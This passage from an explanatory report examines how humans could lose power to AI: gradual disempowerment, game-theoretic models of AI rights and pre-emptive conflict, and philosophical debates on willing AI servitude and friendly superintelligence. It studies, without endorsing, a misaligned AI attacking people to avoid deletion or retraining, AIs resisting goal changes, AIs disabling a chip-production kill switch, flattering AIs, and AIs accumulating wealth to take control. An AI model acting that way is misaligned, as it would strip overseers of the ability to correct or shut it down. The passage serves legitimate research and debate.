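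Nobody in this account has a motive to kill, so even if everyone starved, humans would have gone extinct without being exterminated. It would also be difficult for this process to kill every human. People who owned farmland could refuse to sell it, and those who owned AI firms could buy food at almost any price. Extinction would require even these people to lose their property or its protection, which is the least developed part of the argument.

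### Comfortable dependence

More likely, at least for a time, people will live well on an income they do nothing to earn. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes how they might come to depend on AIs for their decisions too. As AIs become better at choosing a treatment, a job or an investment, people can either keep choosing for themselves and get worse results, or follow the AI's advice and become "something of a slave" to it.

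Each handover of a decision to AIs makes sense on its own. A patient who overrules a doctor with better judgment doesn't obviously gain any freedom worth having. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that not letting trustworthy AIs take over decisions could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

People who no longer practise a skill would find it hard to relearn. After two generations without human farmers, engineers or judges, a country might still have the legal right to dismiss its AIs but have nobody able to do their work. Its people would then be close to permanent disempowerment as Sienicki and Sienicki define it, however comfortable they were. If the arrangement that kept them comfortable began to fail, they could do little about it.

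### Whether obedient AIs would warn their owners

Greenblatt raised the main objection in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He argued that if each AI serves its owner faithfully, and making it do so takes little extra money or effort, people could ask their AIs whether a new arrangement would leave them powerless before adopting it, and choose something else if it would. Greenblatt doesn't think this requires much cooperation, because selfishness alone should lead some shareholders and officials to keep their power. He worries much more about misaligned AIs and about people who use AIs to seize power.

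One co-author agreed that the paper had not directly addressed this objection. He replied that a warning helps only if people can act on it together, and that if cooperating is hard enough, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Two countries in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still fail to end the race. The diplomats might compete to make irreversible threats first, or the weaker side might refuse a complicated treaty because it feared the stronger side had outwitted it.

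He also compared future humans to monkeys who own a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the city's people represent the monkeys honestly and even invest money for them. Others work only for themselves, grow richer and want the land. Taxes and rising prices eventually force the monkeys to sell, and then they run out of money for rent. He admitted that the story is complicated, but it shows how someone with a loyal representative could still lose everything if the representative had to compete with others who had no client to look after.

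Another reply describes two teams of humans and AIs. Team A tells its AIs to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge, which slows it down. Suppose the teams start at the same size and would grow equally fast, except that human control makes B 1% smaller each week than it would have been. After a year B is 0.99⁵², or about 59%, of A's size, and after five years about 7%. Greenblatt expects something closer to a single loss at the start. If B lost 10% once and then grew as fast as A, it would remain at 90% of A's size, and he sees no reason why both teams could not survive. Much of the dispute is about whether human control sets a team back once or keeps slowing it down. The answer probably depends on what human control involves, since an owner who checks his profits once a year slows his AIs far less than one who approves every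 decision.

An obedient AI may also fail to give a warning that its owner doesn't want to hear. One commenter proposed that an AI that satisfies foolish preferences will not make anyone wiser, and called this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". If half of the officials let their AIs negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues. Greenblatt answers that some powerful people will listen even if many don't.

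Kulveit's side also replies that most AIs will belong to companies and governments, not individuals. A chief executive or a prime minister often serves the organisation as much as he directs it, and an AI faithful to the organisation may help it grow at the expense of everyone in it. This seems more realistic than a world where each person has an equally capable AI. But shareholders can still dismiss directors, and voters can dismiss governments, so it is unclear how everyone at the top would lose control.

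The objection therefore gives more reason to expect that humanity will survive than that most people will. If it is right, a few people keep their power and could feed everyone else, but nothing obliges them to. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by obedient AIs is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AIs.

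According to the critique, a more convincing version has AIs that are slightly disobedient but don't seek power. About 20 leading companies compete, along with hundreds that adapt their models, and the AIs that flatter people sell best. People come to see it as normal for AIs to spend some resources on their own projects. Those who object use AI less, earn less and become a shrinking minority. This version explains why people might not act on warnings, but only by dropping the assumption that the AIs are fully obedient. The situation could also be temporary, since millions of AIs working on the problem might soon make their successors either more faithful or much more dangerous.

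Duvenaud is far more pessimistic. He puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of Duvenaud's August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. By doom he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which is broader than extinction.

### Attempts to measure the process

Without measurements, people might not notice that they were losing influence until they had lost it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, the share of economic output that comes from AIs and the share of popular content that AIs produce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that researchers first need a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, one that distinguishes AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. They could then look for warning signs in data collected over time. Duvenaud has described plans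 for a Gradual Disempowerment Index and for language models trained only on text from before a date such as 1950, so that researchers could compare the models' forecasts with what happened.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts with individuals and looks for disempowerment in how they actually use language models. It counts someone as disempowered if following an AI's advice distorts their picture of reality or leads them to judgements that aren't really their own, but not merely because they follow the advice. It also predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs working alone, so the first workers to lose out may be those who refuse to use AI.

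Such research can detect harm to a person's judgement, but gradual disempowerment is mainly a change in who matters to institutions. Someone could see her situation clearly, act on her own values and still have no influence over her government. Tax records might be better evidence of that lack of influence than conversations are.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most of the work until the problem begins to appear, when people will understand it better and have more capable AIs to help. Kulveit and colleagues want to act earlier, for instance by taxing AI revenue and sharing out the proceeds, requiring human oversight of important decisions and building AIs that represent ordinary people. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process.

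Waiting makes sense only if people will still have some leverage when the evidence arrives. In the invented state above, a general strike at the start would have cut off 60% of the budget. If taxes on work had fallen to 30 while the budget had grown to 150, the trend would be obvious and a strike would still cut off 20%. Once those taxes had fallen to 5 in a budget of 300, a strike would cut off less than 2%.

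## Whether keeping AIs as property gives them a reason to attack

Workers can strike because they own their labour, but an AI owns nothing, not even its working time, and the company that owns it may delete it at will. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argue that this gives an AI with aims of its own a strong reason to attack people before they switch it off. They would let AIs own property, make contracts and sue in order to keep people safe, whether or not AIs have feelings.

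### The game without rights

The AI in this model is misaligned, able to plan ahead and roughly as capable as people. People could easily control a much weaker AI, and a much stronger one would have little to fear from them. Suppose the AI's goals overlap by 40% with those of the company that owns it, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%. The company gains by deleting or retraining the old AI, and the police would help if it resisted. The company also owns the AI's time and earnings, so the AI can't use either to pursue its own aims. The company gets most of the benefit of replacing the AI, while everyone who might take the company's side shares the risk of retaliation.

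An AI that foresaw this would have reason to resist, but a limited attack would achieve little. If it killed only the executive who planned to delete it, everyone else would retaliate. People who disabled the AI only temporarily would similarly risk retaliation from it. Each side therefore does better to disempower the other permanently, which is what Salib and Goldstein mean by an attack. For people, an attack can be as simple as shutting the AI down or retraining it. The table lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second.

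| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking, whatever it expects humans to do. If it expects them to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If it expects them to leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

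Only the order of the payoffs matters, and the crucial assumption is that a surprise attack has a higher payoff than peace. Salib and Goldstein think it would, because the winner takes everything that survives and striking first is better than having to defend. They also chose the prisoner's dilemma because it is the hardest such game to escape. If the risk of failure cut the payoff from a surprise attack to 2,500, an AI that expected peace would do better by staying peaceful. The table therefore shows that AIs would attack if the payoff from surprise were high enough, but it doesn't show that the payoff would be that high.

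The AI must also have aims that deletion would frustrate. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which AI models resisted attempts to change their goals, so some AIs may well have such aims. But a fully obedient AI would have no reason to resist if its owner wanted to replace it with a better servant, so in this model owning AIs is dangerous only if they are misaligned.

### Why a right to life would not be enough

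Threatening the AI with punishment would achieve little, since it already expects people to delete it. Salib and Goldstein therefore consider a law against deleting or retraining it. People could still make it work for them all the time. In their example, if the AI accepts this arrangement, its payoff is 1,500 and the humans' is 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a fight, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so nobody attacks.

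This peace depends on the exact numbers. Let *x* be what the obedient AI gets out of the 5,000 that humans could otherwise have taken by attacking it. The AI obeys only if *x* is more than 1,000. Humans gain by making it work only if 5,000 − *x* is more than 3,000, so *x* must be less than 2,000. A deal is therefore possible if *x* is between 1,000 and 2,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no deal would be possible, because *x* would have to be both more than 1,000 and less than 999. The original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

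Oddly, the arrangement would also keep people safe only while they exploited the AI. If they grew kinder and left it to its own projects, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

An AI with a right to life might not trust people to uphold it. People lose whatever the AI gains from this right, so they always have a reason to withdraw it. They have a stronger reason if they expect the AI to become too powerful to control later. An AI that expects to lose the right faces the same incentives as an AI that never had it.

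### How trade could keep the peace

Ordinary buyers and sellers face a small prisoner's dilemma. Whoever receives the goods or the money first is tempted to keep it and give nothing in return. If each expects the other to cheat, they don't trade. A court that makes cheats pay damages removes the temptation, so they can trade and both gain.

People and AIs couldn't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there would be no court left to sue in. But courts could enforce many smaller bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to sue people who damaged it, since otherwise they could force it to work by threatening to damage it.

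In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side and leaves both able to trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 bargains each side has 5,001, more than it could get from a surprise attack. Trade makes both sides richer, which a right to life does not, so each has a reason to keep its promises.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more bargains were needed. But for an impatient enough AI, no number of bargains is enough. With a discount factor of *δ* per bargain, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, the AI can discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace, but this limit falls to about 3% if they trade once a week. As in Thompson's model of taxation and plunder, an AI holds back only if it is patient enough.

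A more serious problem is that the comparison assumes trade goes on creating wealth forever, while a victorious AI gets 5,000 and then nothing. In reality, the AI would go on using what it had seized. In this report's extension of the comparison, the victor also earns something in every later round. If it earns 1 per round, trade overtakes attack after 2,500 rounds. If it earns 4, more than it would get from trade, attack stays ahead however long the game lasts. Here too, people are safe in the long run only if the AI produces more with them than without them.

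Even when trade is worth more than attack, peace isn't certain. Salib and Goldstein point out that the new game can settle into either trade or mutual attack, depending on what each side expects. How confident each side must be depends on what lasting trade is worth to it. Call this *V*, and let *p* be the chance that the other side keeps the peace. Trading is worth *pV*, since the victim of a surprise attack gets nothing. Attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is the better choice when

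*p* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000)

| Number of bargains | Value of trade to each side | Confidence needed that the other side won't attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

A side that expects to gain only slightly more from trade than from attack would have to be almost certain of the other's intentions before choosing trade. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights could help by showing AIs that people mean to cooperate. They would grant the rights early, while people could still dominate the AIs, because giving something up is more convincing than making a promise.

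Some evidence from human conflicts supports the view that trade encourages peace. In Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, there is less violence between them today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one group build machines to do the other's work. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition took the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, even though this ruined much of the country's trade. The Inquisition profited from the seizures, while the rest of the country bore most of the loss.

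### When AIs outgrow human work and human courts

The proposal works only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find prime numbers and is better than people at every job. If its scarcest resource is computer chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its machines, because people can live without chips. If its scarcest resource is energy, it gains by seizing the power stations and letting people starve.

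Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips would be scarce again and people would be useful. That could happen, but chips run on electricity, so an AI that kept adding chips could run short of energy again. People have little control over which shortage the AI will face. Salib and Goldstein concede that "we are dead either way" if an AI has almost no constraints, so giving it rights would make no difference.

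An AI might also stop needing human courts while trade with people was still profitable. It could punish customers who cheated by refusing to serve them again, and settle disputes with other AIs without a human judge. The threat of losing its legal rights would then no longer deter it. Human courts would still matter to people only if somebody could make the AI obey their judgments.

Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest making sure that war remains harmful to AIs. For example, people could prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing that production would hurt AIs much more than people. The system wouldn't have to work every time to discourage an attack. But an AI that knew about it would have good reason to disable it first, or to build chip factories beyond its reach.

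### Whether AIs could buy their way to control

An AI with an income could spend its profits on chips, weapons and political influence, and attack once it could no longer lose. People would then have given up their chance to fight it while it was weaker.

Salib and Goldstein take this danger seriously and would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight, copy themselves freely, or invest in weapons or political influence. They would have no general right to privacy, and might have to report how they used their computing power. The penalty for breaking a rule would depend on how much power the AI stood to gain, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Owning property makes such penalties possible because it gives the AI something to lose.

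They also argue that rights don't make war more likely, since without rights a moderately powerful AI would almost certainly attack. This follows from their model but may not be true of real AIs. If a company could keep a misaligned AI under control for ten years, giving the AI an income during that time could create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist.

AIs may not need to fight to gain power. Suppose they start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 30% a year while human wealth grows by 5%. AIs would own half of all wealth after about 22 years without breaking any laws. A ban on buying political influence would be hard to enforce by then, because AIs would employ many voters and supply much of the government's revenue. People might be alive and rich, but they would have lost most of their influence, and this would still count as peace in the model.

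Withdrawing the rights would be a last resort. Salib and Goldstein expect that people would unite to withdraw them if AIs attempted a takeover and failed. This answers the worry that rights are irreversible, but it also gives AIs a reason to doubt that their rights would last, since a peaceful AI might expect to lose everything if a different AI attacked.

### Laws that keep AIs as property

American legislators have mostly moved in the opposite direction. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that Ohio's House Bill 469 would classify AIs as "nonsentient entities" and prevent them from owning property, managing bank accounts or running companies. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants humans to remain liable for whatever AIs do. Idaho and Utah already have laws against recognising AIs as legal persons. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026)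 reports that since January 2026, people sued in California over harm from an AI they developed, modified or used generally can't argue in their defence that it acted autonomously.

These measures suit obedient AIs because they stop owners from blaming a machine for what they ordered it to do. Liability also gives a company a reason not to build an AI it can't control, since the company would have to pay for some of the harm to other people. But if Salib and Goldstein are right, Ohio's bill would remove a misaligned AI's only peaceful way to pursue its aims, and liability would give the AI's owner another reason to delete it quickly. A legislature could let AIs own property and still hold their makers liable.

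Salib and Goldstein point out that corporations already have the rights they propose for AIs, although corporations aren't human and their goals often conflict with people's. This shows that courts can handle owners that aren't people. It is less reassuring about safety, because a corporation depends on employees who can refuse orders, and an AI with robots would not need employees.

### Whether a willing servant is wronged

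The danger that Salib and Goldstein describe would disappear if engineers could build AIs that wanted only to serve. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that building such AIs would wrong them if they had moral status, meaning that they mattered for their own sake. He doesn't claim that present AIs have moral status, but thinks future ones might.

Bales describes servitude in its least objectionable form. His AI servants enjoy their work, never do anything immoral, and could leave at any time but don't want to. He still thinks their makers would impair their autonomy, or roughly their ability to govern themselves. Everything such an AI wants depends on what somebody else wants. It vacuums, for example, because somebody wants a clean room. Bales compares it to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who defers to her husband in everything, and who seems to lack self-respect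 even if she is content.

Bales also thinks it matters where wants come from. In an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises an easygoing student to make her as industrious as one of her colleagues. The two women now have similar motives, but only the colleague developed hers in her own way. Bales argues that people who create a mind as a tool show it similar disrespect.

Another philosopher, Steve Petersen, has defended creating willing robot servants. He points out that people breed labradors to enjoy retrieving, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the dogs. The servant's makers also haven't left it worse off, because it would not have existed otherwise. On this view, servitude doesn't harm an AI that gets everything it wants.

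Bales replies that labradors want many things besides retrieving. He adds that people can wrong someone without leaving her worse off, as when a husband secretly changes his wife's restaurant order because he thinks she should eat something healthier. He argues that a couple who had a child to sell it into slavery would wrong the child, even if its life was better than no life at all.

The enslaved child is not a very close match for an AI that wants to serve, because an ordinary child would hate being a slave. A child whose parents engineered it to love slavery would be closer, but people who think only satisfaction matters will say that nobody wrongs that child either. The dispute is about whether autonomy has value for a being that doesn't want it, and no example is likely to settle that. Bales admits that he may be projecting human concerns onto AIs. He also claims only that there are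 strong reasons against creating such servants, which other reasons could outweigh. Preventing human extinction might be one such reason.

If engineers could build the servant that Bales describes, it would probably stay obedient, since it would have no other desire that could lead it to stop. But this permanence is part of what Bales objects to. He would object less to an AI that served people to some extent and also had many desires of its own. Such an AI might come to want things its owner would not allow, and Salib and Goldstein expect an AI like that to rebel if the law treats it as property. On Petersen's view, people have no moral reason to change the servant, so its obedience could last as long as the engineering did.

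People might also choose to free AIs because they had come to see them as slaves. Salib and Goldstein doubt that moral arguments alone would persuade people to do this, given that factory farming remains legal and common even though many animals can suffer.

### A friendly master

The philosopher Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that humans would be unfree under a superintelligence even if it cared about them. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers "might decide to keep us as pets". Sparrow thinks being a pet would be terrible even with the kindest owner.

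He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. According to Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases, even if he never does. A master who lets his slave do what she likes still dominates her. Pettit suggests testing for domination by asking whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. People who depended on a superintelligence's goodwill would have good reason to flatter it.

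Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence could threaten people's freedom even if it asked them what they wanted and then did it. He says citizens are free under a government only if they can resist it when it stops listening, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so they would be free only if it were unable to act against them, and Sparrow doubts that engineers could ensure this. He concludes that people have strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

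Someone could accept all of this and still prefer a kind master to an early death from a disease the master could cure. Sparrow allows that people might sometimes be right to accept such a master. His argument also applies to human masters. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, everyone outside the committee is subject to its will, and unenhanced people might be subject to the will of transhumans. If domination is what matters, an obedient AI under a stranger's command is no better than a friendly AI with its own aims.

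An owner may also be unable to keep control of his AI. If it is far more intelligent than he is, he probably can't force it to obey, so it will obey only as long as it wants to. He could try to fix its aims permanently, but Sparrow warns that the AI's fixed idea of what is good for people might differ from theirs, and nobody could then correct it. If its aims remain open to change, people can correct mistakes, but a thief or rival who gained access could change them too, so the owner would keep control only as long as his security held.
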